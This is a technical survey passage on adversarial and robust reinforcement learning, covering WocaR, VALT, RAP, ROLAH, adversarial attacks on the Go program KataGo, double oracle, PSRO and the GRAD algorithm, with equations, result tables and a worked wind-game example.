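Alternating training is expensive because the robot has to walk once for the agent's lesson and again for the adversary's. Liang and colleagues avoided the second walk in 2022 with WocaR, short for worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning. WocaR trains an extra critic to predict the return under the worst state attack:

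$$\underline{Q}(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{a'\in A_{\text{adv}}(s')}\underline{Q}(s',a')\Big].$$

Here A_adv(s′) is the set of actions that some permitted false reading could make the agent choose in state s′. Convex relaxation bounds that set, and a gradient search looks for the lowest-value action within those bounds. The agent then learns from a mixture of the ordinary and worst-case values. WocaR keeps the policy and its critics, and has no attacker to train or discard.

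*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) further reduces the new experience needed for training by reusing old experience. Unlike PPO, SAC is off-policy, so it can store past steps in a replay buffer and train on them many times. This complicates training an ATLA attacker, because the stored steps record how an earlier version of the agent reacted to false readings.

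The new method, virtual alternative training (VALT), gets around this by using the agent's critic for both players, which works because the game is zero-sum. The damage from reporting ŝ in state s follows from the actions that the current policy would take on seeing ŝ and from the critic's estimate of what those actions are worth in s. The resulting "soft" adversary reports ŝ with probability

$$\nu(\hat s\mid s)\;\propto\;p(\hat s\mid s)\,\exp\big(-V(s,\hat s)/\alpha\big),$$

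where p is the uniform distribution over the ball, V(s, ŝ) is the agent's expected return if it sees ŝ in state s, and α controls how strongly the adversary prefers damaging reports. If three equally available readings would lead to returns of 10, 8 and 4, then with α = 2 the adversary reports the worst of them 84% of the time. With α = 20 it does so only 39% of the time, which is close to random noise.

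VALT-SOFT trains a small model to imitate this distribution, without any further walking. VALT-EPS approximates the distribution by mixing random readings with the worst one that a gradient search can find. Both methods keep the replay buffer. Too much adversarial data can still do harm. When every reading in training was false, VALT-SOFT became overly pessimistic and failed to learn properly on Ant. An even mix of true and false readings generally worked well.

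The paper tested all these methods against eight kinds of attack. The table gives each method's lowest average return across those attacks and its number of training steps in millions.

| Method | Steps (Ant) | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5 (10) | −128 | 871 | 540 | −404 |
| PPO with smoothness | 5 (10) | 2,839 | 1,528 | 281 | 3,196 |
| ATLA | 10 (20) | 3,504 | 1,806 | 2,359 | 2,408 |
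| PA-ATLA | 10 (20) | 3,235 | 1,020 | 1,625 | 2,700 |
| WocaR | 2 (10) | 1,566 | 1,575 | 3,791 | −637 |
| SAC | 0.5–1.5 (3) | −51 | 2,979 | 337 | −1,953 |
| SAC with smoothness | 0.5–1.5 (3) | 2,026 | 2,947 | 5,180 | 68 |
| VALT-EPS | 0.5–1.5 (3) | 4,647 | 3,212 | 3,442 | 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 0.5–1.5 (3) | 3,584 | 2,986 | 4,981 | 2,757 |

Most of the ATLA and PA-ATLA agents also used smoothness regularisation. No method is best in every environment. VALT-EPS leads on HalfCheetah and Hopper, but a smoothness method beats both versions of VALT on Walker2D and Ant. WocaR is the best of the PPO methods on Walker2D and the worst on Ant, where its score falls from 5,501 without an attack to −637 with one.

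Part of VALT's advantage comes from SAC itself. On Hopper, SAC with no defence scores higher than every PPO defence. But using SAC in the alternating procedure doesn't give the same results as VALT. In the same paper, a SAC agent trained in turns with a PPO attacker took 6.5 million steps on Walker2D and reached a worst score of only 1,343.

The scores also depend heavily on which algorithm trained the attackers. The PPO walker with smoothness kept a return of at least 3,967 against attackers trained with PPO, but attackers trained with SAC reduced it to less than 300.

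### The same idea for action attacks

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, also from 2025, trains a worst-case critic for action attacks. The adversary adds a perturbation δ to the agent's action, with no component larger than ε, and the critic learns from

$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a)\leftarrow R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')}\big[Q_{\text{adv}}(s',a'+\delta)\big]\Big].$$

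The minimum comes before the average over the agent's actions, so this adversary picks δ without seeing which action the agent has drawn. A gradient search finds an approximate δ. The agent also keeps an ordinary critic and learns from a weighted mix of the two critics, with 40% to 60% of the weight on the ordinary one.

The paper applies this to PPO and to TD3, an off-policy algorithm whose policies are deterministic. In the TD3 version, OA-TD3, a policy change that raises the ordinary return sometimes lowers the worst-case return. When the updates for the two returns conflict, OA-TD3 removes the part of each that directly opposes the other. Without this step, it lost about 500 points of ordinary return on both Walker2D and Hopper.

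On Walker2D, the new version of PPO (OA-PPO) raised the natural return from 4,324 to 4,705 and the return under the strongest attack from 1,319 to 1,936. On Hopper, the attacked return rose from 1,473 to 2,575. OA-TD3 brought a smaller improvement on Walker2D under the strongest attack, from 740 to 1,172. Agents trained alongside an attacker, in the PR-MDP and NR-MDP models, reached 1,070 in the same test, but their natural return was only 2,616, compared with 4,725 for OA-TD3. The strongest attack in these tests used the same kind of worst-case critic as the defence. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning might exploit weaknesses that an attack based on such a critic does not.

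### Cautious behaviour with ordinary learning

Does experience of attacks make an agent robust, or does the protection come from how the agent acts afterwards? Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, separated the two for a defence that Sun and Zheng had published in 2024. It uses Q-learning, which estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action in each state and normally takes the action with the highest value. The 2024 defence also keeps a set M of all the states that the agent could be in, given its past readings and actions. It chooses

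$$\arg\max_a\;\min_{m\in M}Q(m,a),$$

the action with the best worst case. Suppose M contains two cells of a grid. Moving right is worth 8 in one and −10 in the other, while moving up is worth 5 and 4. An agent that trusts a reading of the first cell moves right. The cautious rule moves up, because the worst outcome there is 4.

The 2024 defence uses this caution both to choose actions and to update Q. The new variant, PB-GT, uses the cautious rule to collect training data under attack, but updates Q in the ordinary way. It drops the caution once training ends, so it takes no more computation to run than ordinary Q-learning. Venkatesh and colleagues then tested each set of learned values with both the cautious and the ordinary rule for choosing actions. Their main test was a 5 × 5 grid with a reward of 10, a bomb worth −10 and a penalty of 1 per step, for up to 1,000 steps. The last column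 shows the worst result across 21 learned attackers and no attack, averaged over 500 training runs.

| How the agent learned Q | How it acts | No attack | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | Ordinary | 7 | −969 |
| PB-GT | Ordinary | 7 | −950 |
| PB-GT | Cautious | −732 | −848 |
| Cautious updates | Ordinary | −15 | −976 |
| Cautious updates | Cautious | −687 | −744 |

PB-GT barely improved on ordinary Q-learning, so experience of attacks was not enough here. Most of the protection came from acting cautiously, which severely hurt performance on this grid. M usually contained three or four cells even without an attacker, and about 70% of the cautious agent's episodes ran to the 1,000-step limit.

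The results were more useful on a continuous version of the grid, where the fully cautious agent scored 3.7 without an attack, close to ordinary Q-learning's 4.1. Against learned attackers it scored 1.3, while ordinary Q-learning fell to −18 and PB-GT to −14. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the cautious rule also protected an agent that had never trained under attack. Using the agent's existing learned values, it kept the maximum score of 500 under both random noise and a search-based attack, while the ordinary rule fell to about 300 under each. In both tasks, the program computed M from the exact equations of motion, which a real robot would not have. On CartPole, a trained version of the cautious agent also needed roughly one millisecond per decision, about 34 times as much computing as ordinary Q-learning.

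## Why can training against a single adversary fail?

RARL and ATLA keep only the latest adversary, so the agent never has to prepare for two different attacks at once. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) illustrates the danger with a robot trying to walk east in a side wind.

### A robot in the wind

Suppose the wind blows steadily from the north or the south for a whole episode, and the robot can lean north, lean south or brace itself. With payoffs invented for illustration, the game is:

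| | Wind from the north | Wind from the south |
|---|---|---|
| **Lean north** | 10 | 0 |
| **Lean south** | 0 | 10 |
| **Brace** | 7 | 7 |

Leaning into the wind works best, and leaning the wrong way makes the robot fall. Bracing is slower but works in either wind.

If training starts with a north wind, the robot's best response is to lean north, which scores 10. The adversary then trains against a robot that leans north, and switches to a south wind, which cuts the score to 0. The robot switches to leaning south, the adversary goes back to a north wind, and the cycle repeats. The robot never learns to brace, because the correct lean always scores 3 more than bracing against the current wind. Whenever training stops, the robot is leaning one way or the other, and a new attacker can hold its score to 0. The robot scores a perfect 10 at the end of each of its own training phases, so the problem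 isn't visible in the training record.

The objective of maximising the worst case would lead the robot to brace, because bracing has a worst case of 7 and each lean has a worst case of 0. Alternating training misses this because it compares the robot's options only under the current wind. It could settle on a pair of fixed policies that were best responses to each other, but this game has no such pair, because the robot can guarantee at most 7 with one fixed choice but can earn 10 against either fixed wind. At an equilibrium, the robot braces and the adversary draws the wind at random for each episode, with a probability of between 30% and 70% for north. Neither lean then averages more than 7, so bracing is a best response. Without the option to brace, the game would be matching pennies with different payoffs, and the robot would have to randomise too.

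In practice, RARL and ATLA adjust each network gradually instead of jumping to a full best response, so they may cycle less regularly than this, or not at all.

### Why one random adversary is not enough

A single adversary could in principle learn to randomise, but most policies for simulated robots draw each action from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution whose mean and spread the network outputs at every step. If the spread is small, the adversary acts like a steady wind from one side, and the robot learns to lean against it. The robot may then keep leaning, and become unstable, when there is no wind.

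When an adversary draws each push from a wide Gaussian centred on zero, the pushes mostly cancel. Suppose the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1 and a steady wind has a strength of 1. Over 1,000 steps, the steady wind averages +1 or −1, depending on its direction, while the average of the Gaussian pushes is typically about 0.03 away from zero. A robot trained against the Gaussian pushes learns to cope with jitter but remains unprepared for a strong wind that keeps blowing from one side.

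Vinitsky and colleagues mention that giving the adversary a random number as an extra input could fix the problem, because the adversary could use it to pick a side at the start of each episode. They did not test this idea and trained several adversaries instead.

### Training against a population

Their method, robustness via adversarial populations (RAP), starts with one agent and n adversaries, all with random network parameters. It then repeats two steps:

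1. For each episode, draw one adversary, with equal probability for all n, and let it perturb the agent's actions.
2. After a batch of episodes, use PPO to update the agent on all of them, and each adversary on only those in which it took part.

The objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\nu_1,\dots,\nu_n}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n J(\pi,\nu_i).$$

RAP does not reward its adversaries for differing from one another. It relies on their random starting points and on noise in the updates to keep them different.

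In the experiments, an adversary could change each torque, which normally ranges from −1 to 1, by up to 0.25 in either direction. The program limited the two players' actions separately, because limiting their sum would have let the agent cancel a push by keeping its own torque at the maximum.

To check for overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues swapped adversaries between agents from different training runs. Agents trained with one adversary did well against their own but very badly against those from other runs. Agents trained with three adversaries generally did well against both. The failure of the single-adversary agents is striking because they lost to adversaries that had never trained against them. The success of the three-adversary agents is weaker evidence, since their new opponents had not trained against them either and may simply have been weak. The results for these agents also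 show only an average over the three adversaries from each run.

Vinitsky and colleagues also tested Hopper, Ant and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, with altered physics and no adversary. One set of conditions, which they also used to choose training settings, varied the torso's mass and the overall friction. A separate set of eight tests gave some body parts high friction and others low. The table shows average returns over ten training runs and includes domain randomisation, a method without an adversary.

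| Robot and conditions | No adversary | One adversary | RAP, three | RAP, five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mass and friction | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, eight tests | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah, mass and friction | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| HalfCheetah, eight tests | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
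| Ant, mass and friction | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
| Ant, eight tests | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

RAP clearly helped on Hopper, helped somewhat on HalfCheetah and made almost no difference on Ant. In five of the eight Hopper tests, agents trained against three adversaries earned returns of 2,080 to 2,240, while those trained against one earned at most 1,200. In the other three tests, RAP scored about 600, barely more than an agent trained without an adversary.

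Training against a single adversary did not help the Hopper agent handle changes in mass and friction, although Pinto and colleagues had reported gains from RARL in similar tests. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that RARL benefited from hand-picked points of attack, such as the feet.

On Hopper, average performance across the eight tests rose as the population grew to three adversaries, then tended to fall as it grew to eleven, the largest size tried. Every run had the same total amount of experience, so each adversary in a larger population had fewer episodes to learn from. That may explain the decline, but the experiments didn't isolate the cause. They also didn't establish why RAP works. The population may approximate a mixed equilibrium, or it may just make it more likely that at least one adversary is strong.

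### Domain randomisation

In domain randomisation, a designer chooses a range for each uncertain physical quantity, such as mass or friction. The simulator draws new values from these ranges for every episode, and the agent learns to maximise its average return. In this comparison, the agent had a considerable advantage because it trained on the same ranges of mass and friction that the first set of conditions used.

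As expected, the randomised agent had the highest scores on Hopper and Ant. But on HalfCheetah it scored 3,864, far below the 5,659 of an agent that had always trained with normal physics. It had learned to run well at low friction and did worse elsewhere. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that an agent trained to maximise its average score can sacrifice performance in some conditions for others. But plain PPO had a higher average over the same conditions the randomised agent had trained on, so the training must also have gone wrong, as they acknowledge.

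Domain randomisation's results depended on the chosen friction range. The original range was 0.1 to 0.9 times normal friction, but with a range of 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomisation produced the most robust HalfCheetah agent. RAP doesn't need anyone to choose such ranges, although someone still has to decide what the adversary can push and how hard.

### When most of the adversaries agree

Drawing adversaries with equal probability can also mislead the agent. Suppose a population contains three north winds and one south wind. Leaning north gives an average payoff of 7.5 and bracing gives 7, so the robot learns to lean north. A south wind then reduces its payoff to 0, even though a quarter of its training episodes had a south wind.

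Training against a larger population does not guarantee that the robot learns to brace. If a coin flip sets the direction of each wind, the robot learns to brace in 75% of populations of three, 37.5% of populations of four and 77% of populations of eleven. In the rest, one direction is common enough that leaning earns more reward than bracing.

RAP's adversaries keep learning, which can correct the imbalance. Against a robot that leans north, each north wind would do better by switching to south. If one of the three switches, the population is evenly split, the average reward for leaning is only 5, and the robot does better by bracing. But if all three switch together, every wind is a south wind and the original cycle resumes. Frozen adversaries can't correct the imbalance, so a method that stores old policies needs another way to decide how often the agent should face each one.

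### Training against the worst few

*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) introduces ROLAH, which trains the agent against only the most damaging adversaries in a population. Each round, ROLAH runs the agent against all m adversaries and ranks them by the agent's return. It updates the k adversaries that hurt the agent most, ranks the population again, and trains the agent against the k that now hurt it most. The experiments used ten adversaries with k = 3. When k = m, the agent's objective is the same as in RAP.

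In the population with three north winds and one south wind, the three worst winds for a robot that leans north give rewards of 0, 10 and 10. The average is 6.7, so bracing now scores higher. Bracing also scores higher when the average covers only the worst wind (k = 1) or the two worst (k = 2). But if k = 1 and the updates are large, the robot may still not learn to brace, because it may keep switching between leaning north and leaning south as its worst wind changes.

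Dong and colleagues give two arguments for the method. The first is that one adversary can get stuck in a poor strategy, whereas a varied population is more likely to include a strong one. They prove that if m fixed adversaries are drawn independently and m is large enough, the worst of them comes close to the worst possible adversary with probability 1 − δ. The number needed depends on the chance that a single draw comes that close. If that chance is 1%, reaching 95% confidence takes 299 adversaries. Ten are enough only if the chance is at least about 26%, which seems optimistic for randomly chosen neural networks. Dong and colleagues accept that the conditions are hard to meet in practice, and train the adversaries instead of fixing them.

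They also argue that averaging over the worst k adversaries makes the agent less pessimistic than preparing for the single worst case. But if at least k adversaries learned the most damaging attack, this average would equal the worst case. Averaging therefore makes the agent less pessimistic only to the extent that some of those k adversaries learn less damaging attacks.

In the main experiments, Dong and colleagues trained new attackers against each finished agent. The returns below use the paper's normalised scale, where higher is better.

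| Robot | No adversary | RARL | RAP | ROLAH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker2D | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

ROLAH leads on all three robots. When every method used PPO instead of trust region policy optimisation, ROLAH kept its lead on HalfCheetah and Walker2D, but on Hopper RARL did just as well (0.88 against 0.87) and RAP fell to 0.68. The comparison may also understate RAP's performance, because RAP was given ten adversaries, more than had worked best on Hopper in its own paper. Selecting which adversaries to update seems to matter, since ROLAH's attacked return on Hopper fell from 0.84 to 0.63 when it updated all ten in each round instead of the worst three.

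### Adding noise to the search

A mixed strategy can also be a probability distribution over network parameters. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, look for an equilibrium between two such distributions, one for each player. They approximate the distributions by adding random noise to ordinary training. If θ stands for the agent's parameters and ω for the adversary's, each update of the agent is

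$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\omega)+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\epsilon\,\xi,$$

where η is the step size, ε is the noise level (not the attack budget) and ξ is a fresh Gaussian draw. The adversary's update has the opposite sign on the gradient. This procedure, called Langevin dynamics, keeps the parameters moving among good values instead of letting them settle on one.

A simple game in which each player chooses one number shows why noise can help. The agent chooses θ to maximise θ²ω² − θω, and the adversary chooses ω to minimise it. The equilibrium is θ = ω = 0, with a payoff of 0. At θ = 1 and ω = 0.5, the payoff is −0.25 and both gradients are zero, so ordinary gradient training stops. The adversary has no better choice of ω, but any other θ would give the agent a higher payoff. Kamalaruban and colleagues proved that ordinary gradient training ends at such a point whenever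 it starts with θω above 0.5. Noise moves the players away from it on average. With a step size of 0.1, the expected value of θω falls from 0.5 to about 0.489 in two steps.

The paper claims only that the noise makes training more stable, and leaves open whether a mixed equilibrium is a better goal. Its algorithm returns one final network for each player, so the finished agent doesn't draw from a mixture of policies.

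On eight simulated robot tasks, the noisy method generally kept more of its return than ordinary adversarial training when mass and friction changed. It also balanced an inverted pendulum, which Tessler and colleagues' method had failed to do. However, the search for good settings covered 24 combinations for the noisy method and six for each of the other methods. Agents trained with the noise but no adversary also did as well as, or better than, agents from ordinary adversarial training. The noise may therefore improve robustness for reasons that have little to do with equilibria.

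### Repeated attacks on a Go program

The board game Go is a harder test of repeated adversarial training because the adversary is the opposing player, limited only by the rules. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a smaller group, then captures the ring. It won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, although amateurs can easily beat the adversary.

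In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include a small share of games that start from such positions. This stopped the original adversary, but the adversary beat KataGo again after further training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions and tried a more thorough defence. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. When KataGo trained, it played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

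The table shows how often new attacks won. "Visits" measure how much KataGo searches before each move, and 64 are enough for superhuman play.

| Defended version | Attack | Visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New non-ring attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
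| After nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |

More search usually helps the defender. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the ring attack on the December 2023 version won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits. But the separately trained adversary used less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended program.

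This failure differs from the cycle in the wind game. With a modest amount of search, the final KataGo could beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, because its training data still included games against them. But it could not defend against new variations of their attacks, most of which were still ring attacks that a person would find easy to stop. Keeping old adversaries in the population can prevent forgetting, but it doesn't ensure that the agent learns a defence that works against adversaries outside the population.

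KataGo's convolutional network wasn't the cause either. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer instead, and a ring attack beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The KataGo project released its first version with transformer support in July 2026 and added the first transformers to its training run in August. They are stronger than its earlier networks, but nobody appears to have published a test of ring attacks against them.

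Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took about 18 times as much computing as training the defence. Tseng and colleagues suggest either developing attacks that take less computing to find, so that the program can train against many more of them, or using a method such as PSRO to discover and remove weaknesses automatically. They did not test PSRO on Go.

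## How does a population method find an equilibrium?

PSRO, the method that the Go researchers suggested but did not try, grew out of an older algorithm called double oracle. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced that algorithm for a robot that must cross a room while an adversary watches through hidden sensors. (This is a different McMahan from the one who worked on the lava grid.) The robot knows the map and what a sensor would see from any spot, but it cannot detect the sensors, so it learns nothing on the way that could change its plan. It therefore chooses a whole route in advance, and the adversary chooses where to place the sensors, without either seeing the other's choice. Each placement makes some positions more costly to pass through, and the robot wants the lowest expected total cost.

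On a map of a hall at Carnegie Mellon University, the adversary could put one sensor in any of four spots, facing any of eight directions. The robot's best plan was a mixture of routes, and the adversary's relied almost entirely on four of the 32 placements, with probabilities of 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.11.

Such a game can be solved by writing out the full payoff matrix, with a row for every route and a column for every placement, but the matrix soon becomes too large. Two sensors and 100 possible sites give 4,950 placements. Finding the best route against one known mixture of placements is much easier, because an ordinary route planner can do it. Double oracle needs a routine like this, called an "oracle", for each player. It starts with a tiny matrix and adds a row or column only when an oracle returns it as a best response.

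### The double oracle loop

Each player has a population, a finite set of stored policies that can start with a single arbitrary one. The two populations define a small matrix game, the meta-game, in which each player's move is to choose one of its stored policies. Double oracle repeats three steps:

1. Solve the meta-game. The solution, a meta-Nash equilibrium, is a pair of mixtures from which neither player can gain by switching to another policy in its own population.
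2. For each player, find a best response to the other's mixture among all the policies that the full game allows.
3. Add these best responses to the populations. If both were already there, stop.

The first step is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. Let $U_{ij}$ be the agent's return when its policy i meets the adversary's policy j, and let $x_i$ be the probability that the agent plays policy i. The agent's mixture solves

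$$\max_{x,\,v}\; v\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_i U_{ij}\ge v\ \text{ for every } j,\qquad \sum_i x_i=1,\qquad x_i\ge 0.$$

Each inequality requires the agent's mixture to earn at least v against one stored adversary, and the solver finds the mixture that makes v as large as possible. The adversary's mixture solves the opposite problem of minimising the most that the agent can earn. The solver reports this mixture in the same calculation, as the "dual variables" of the inequalities. A stored adversary against which the agent earns more than v gets a probability of zero, because its inequality does not limit v.

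The second step also shows how close the players are to an equilibrium of the full game. The agent's best response to the adversary's mixture earns at least as much as any agent strategy can guarantee, so its payoff is an upper bound on the game's value. The agent's average payoff when the adversary best responds to its mixture is a lower bound, because the mixture guarantees at least that much. The gap between the two bounds is the exploitability. McMahan, Gordon and Blum stop the loop once the gap falls below a chosen tolerance, even if the populations are still growing.

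### The robot in the wind again

In the wind game, the robot earns 10 for leaning into the wind, 0 for leaning the wrong way, and 7 for bracing in either wind. Suppose the robot starts with only "lean north" and the adversary with only "north wind". The table shows the robot's returns.

| Round | Robot's population | Adversary's population | Meta-Nash equilibrium | Robot's best response | Adversary's best response | Exploitability |
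|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lean north | North | Lean north; north | Lean north (10) | South (0) | 10 |
| 2 | Lean north | North, south | Lean north; south | Lean south (10) | South (0) | 10 |
| 3 | Lean north, lean south | North, south | Each lean half the time; each wind half the time | Brace (7) | Either wind (5) | 2 |
| 4 | Lean north, lean south, brace | North, south | Brace; north 30% to 70% of the time | Brace (7) | Either wind (7) | 0 |

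In the first two rounds, the players keep switching to counter each other, as they do in alternating training. By round 3, both leans and both winds are stored, so the cycle cannot start again. If x is the probability of leaning north, the linear program maximises v subject to 10x ≥ v and 10(1 − x) ≥ v, which gives x = 1/2 and v = 5. The adversary must also mix its two winds equally. Each lean averages only 5 against that mixture, so bracing becomes the robot's best response for the first time.

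Once bracing joins the population, adding the two inequalities gives v ≤ 5 + 2z, where z is the probability of bracing. The solver therefore sets z = 1 and gets v = 7. Both leans stay in the population, but their probability is zero. The adversary can use any mixture with between 30% and 70% north wind, and neither player has a policy that improves on the result.

In round 3, neither player could gain by switching policies within the meta-game, but exploitability in the full game was still 2. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) measures the two separately, because a population can be in equilibrium and still lack a policy that a player would gain by switching to.

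Double oracle saved no work in this example, because it ended up with every policy in the game. The same happens in rock-paper-scissors, because its only equilibrium uses all three moves. The method saves work when most policies never become a best response. On one version of the map with 92 possible sensor placements, it finished in 30 rounds, so it considered only about a third of the placements and a tiny fraction of the routes.

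### Copies in the population

RAP drew its adversaries equally often, so three north winds and one south wind could lead the robot to lean north. Exact double oracle never stores the same policy twice, but different trained networks can easily behave in much the same way. Suppose the robot has all three of its policies and faces those four winds. The linear program now has four inequalities, but three are identical, so the duplicates rule out no further strategies and the robot still braces. The adversary's total probability of a north wind also stays between 30% and 70%, however it divides this among the three copies.

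*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows the same effect with three game-playing programs. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99% of the time, and at equilibrium each has a probability of one third. When a copy of C is added, the two Cs share C's third and nothing else changes. A plain average over all opponents now rates B best and A worst, because C, which loses to B and beats A, is counted twice.

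To get that even split, Balduzzi and colleagues choose the equilibrium with the highest entropy, the one that spreads probability most evenly. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this rule protects against copies only in two-player zero-sum games. In the game of Chicken, which is not zero-sum, adding a second copy of "go straight" changes which equilibrium the rule selects. A population method whose adversary had a reward like RACER's could therefore lose this protection.

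Copies of a policy still waste training time, and no choice of probabilities can make up for a missing policy. For example, if all four winds came from the north, the robot would lean north at the meta-Nash equilibrium.

### From exact answers to trained networks

For the walker, nobody can compute an exact best response or look up the exact return of one policy against another. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) replaced both with estimates and named the result policy space response oracles (PSRO). PSRO starts with one policy per player that acts at random.

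PSRO finds an approximate best response by training a new neural network with reinforcement learning. At the start of each training episode, it draws one stored opponent from the current mixture, and that opponent does not learn. The new network's input does not identify which opponent was drawn, but its environment is otherwise fixed, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can train it.

To fill in the payoff matrix, the program runs episodes between each new policy and every stored opponent and averages the returns. Going from five policies per player to six adds 11 match-ups. These averages contain sampling error. If single-episode returns have a standard deviation of 500, the average of 100 episodes is typically off by about 50.

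Errors of that kind can change the mixture completely while barely reducing the agent's payoff. Suppose bracing in the wind game really earned 4.9, slightly less than the average of 5 from mixing the two leans. If a noisy estimate put bracing at 5.1, the linear program would switch from never bracing to always bracing, and the robot would earn only 0.1 less. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that in any symmetric zero-sum game, a player that uses the equilibrium of the estimated game could gain at most the largest error in the matrix by switching strategies.

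PSRO also leaves open how to weight the stored opponents. *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), lists three ways in which PSRO generalises double oracle: it allows different weightings, approximate responses and simulated payoffs. Putting all the weight on the newest opponent gives iterated best response, which ordinary adversarial training resembles. Equal weights give fictitious play, and meta-Nash weights give double oracle.

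Other weights can work better than the meta-Nash equilibrium. In round 2 of the wind game, the equilibrium put all its weight on the south wind, so the robot's next policy prepared only for that. With equal weights, the robot would have met both winds and learned to brace a round sooner. Fictitious play uses equal weights, but it counts every repeated choice again and never drops an early mistake. After three rounds, half of the robot's stored choices would still be "lean north", and the mixture would score only 3.5 against a south wind.

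Lanctot and colleagues compromise by giving every stored policy a minimum probability. In round 2, a minimum of just over 30% for the north wind would have made bracing the best response. A similar problem appears in *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), where a language model writes each new policy as a program. The paper suggests that the equilibrium often concentrates on the newest policy, so the model writes a narrow response to that policy. Prompts that always showed the model several opponents seemed to encourage more general programs.

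In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) allow different weights for training new policies and for measuring exploitability. They searched for good weighting rules with AlphaEvolve, an AI system that repeatedly rewrites and tests code. The rule it found was competitive with the best human-designed ones across 18 games, most of them small card and dice games. The experiments used exact best responses and exact payoffs, so they don't show how well the rule would work with the errors of trained networks.

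Many large applications also solve the meta-game only approximately. According to Wang and colleagues, they usually adjust the weights a little at a time, raising the weight of policies that do well. Each new policy then needs a starting weight. Suppose two stored policies have weights of 2 and 1 when a third arrives. A common approach resets all three to a probability of one third, which discards what the program had learned about the first two. *Virtual Double Oracle* instead calculates the weight that the new policy would have had if it had been there from the start. If that weight is 3, the probabilities become 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, and the older policies keep their ratio of two to one. The starting weight matters less when the populations are small, because solving a linear program with a few dozen policies takes a fraction of a second.

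### The GRAD algorithm

GRAD applies PSRO, with meta-Nash weights, to an agent under attack. Liang and colleagues set out the algorithm as follows:

1. Start with a set of agent policies and a set of adversary policies. Estimate the agent's return for every pair and store the results in a payoff matrix.
2. Compute a meta-Nash equilibrium. It consists of a mixture σₐ over the agent's policies and a mixture σᵥ over the adversary's.
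3. Train a new agent policy. In each training iteration, draw an adversary from σᵥ, keep it fixed, collect a batch of experience under its attack, and update the new policy.
4. Add the new policy to the agent's population.
5. Train a new adversary in the same way, against fixed agent policies drawn from σₐ.
6. Add the new adversary to the adversary's population.
7. Estimate the returns missing from the matrix, compute a new meta-Nash equilibrium and go back to step 3, unless the players have reached an approximate equilibrium.

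GRAD's training data are much the same as ATLA's, but each player meets different opponents. In step 3, the agent learns from the false readings it received. Under an action attack, the readings are true, but the environment receives a different action from the one the agent chose. In step 5, the adversary learns from the true states and the agent's reward with the sign reversed.

GRAD trains the new adversary after the new agent policy, but against σₐ, which was computed before that policy existed and so gives it no weight. Both players therefore respond to the same pair of older mixtures, as in double oracle, whereas ATLA's adversary trains only against the newest agent. In GRAD, an adversary can learn to exploit a new agent policy only in the next round or later, and only if the new equilibrium gives that policy some weight.

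The stopping test uses the two newly trained policies as approximations of exact best responses. In an invented example, the new agent policy averages 4,300 against σᵥ, and σₐ averages 4,100 against the new adversary. The estimated exploitability is the difference, 200. If the new agent policy had averaged only 4,050, the estimate would be −50. True exploitability can never be negative, so a negative estimate means that training has failed to find a policy as good as the existing mixture.

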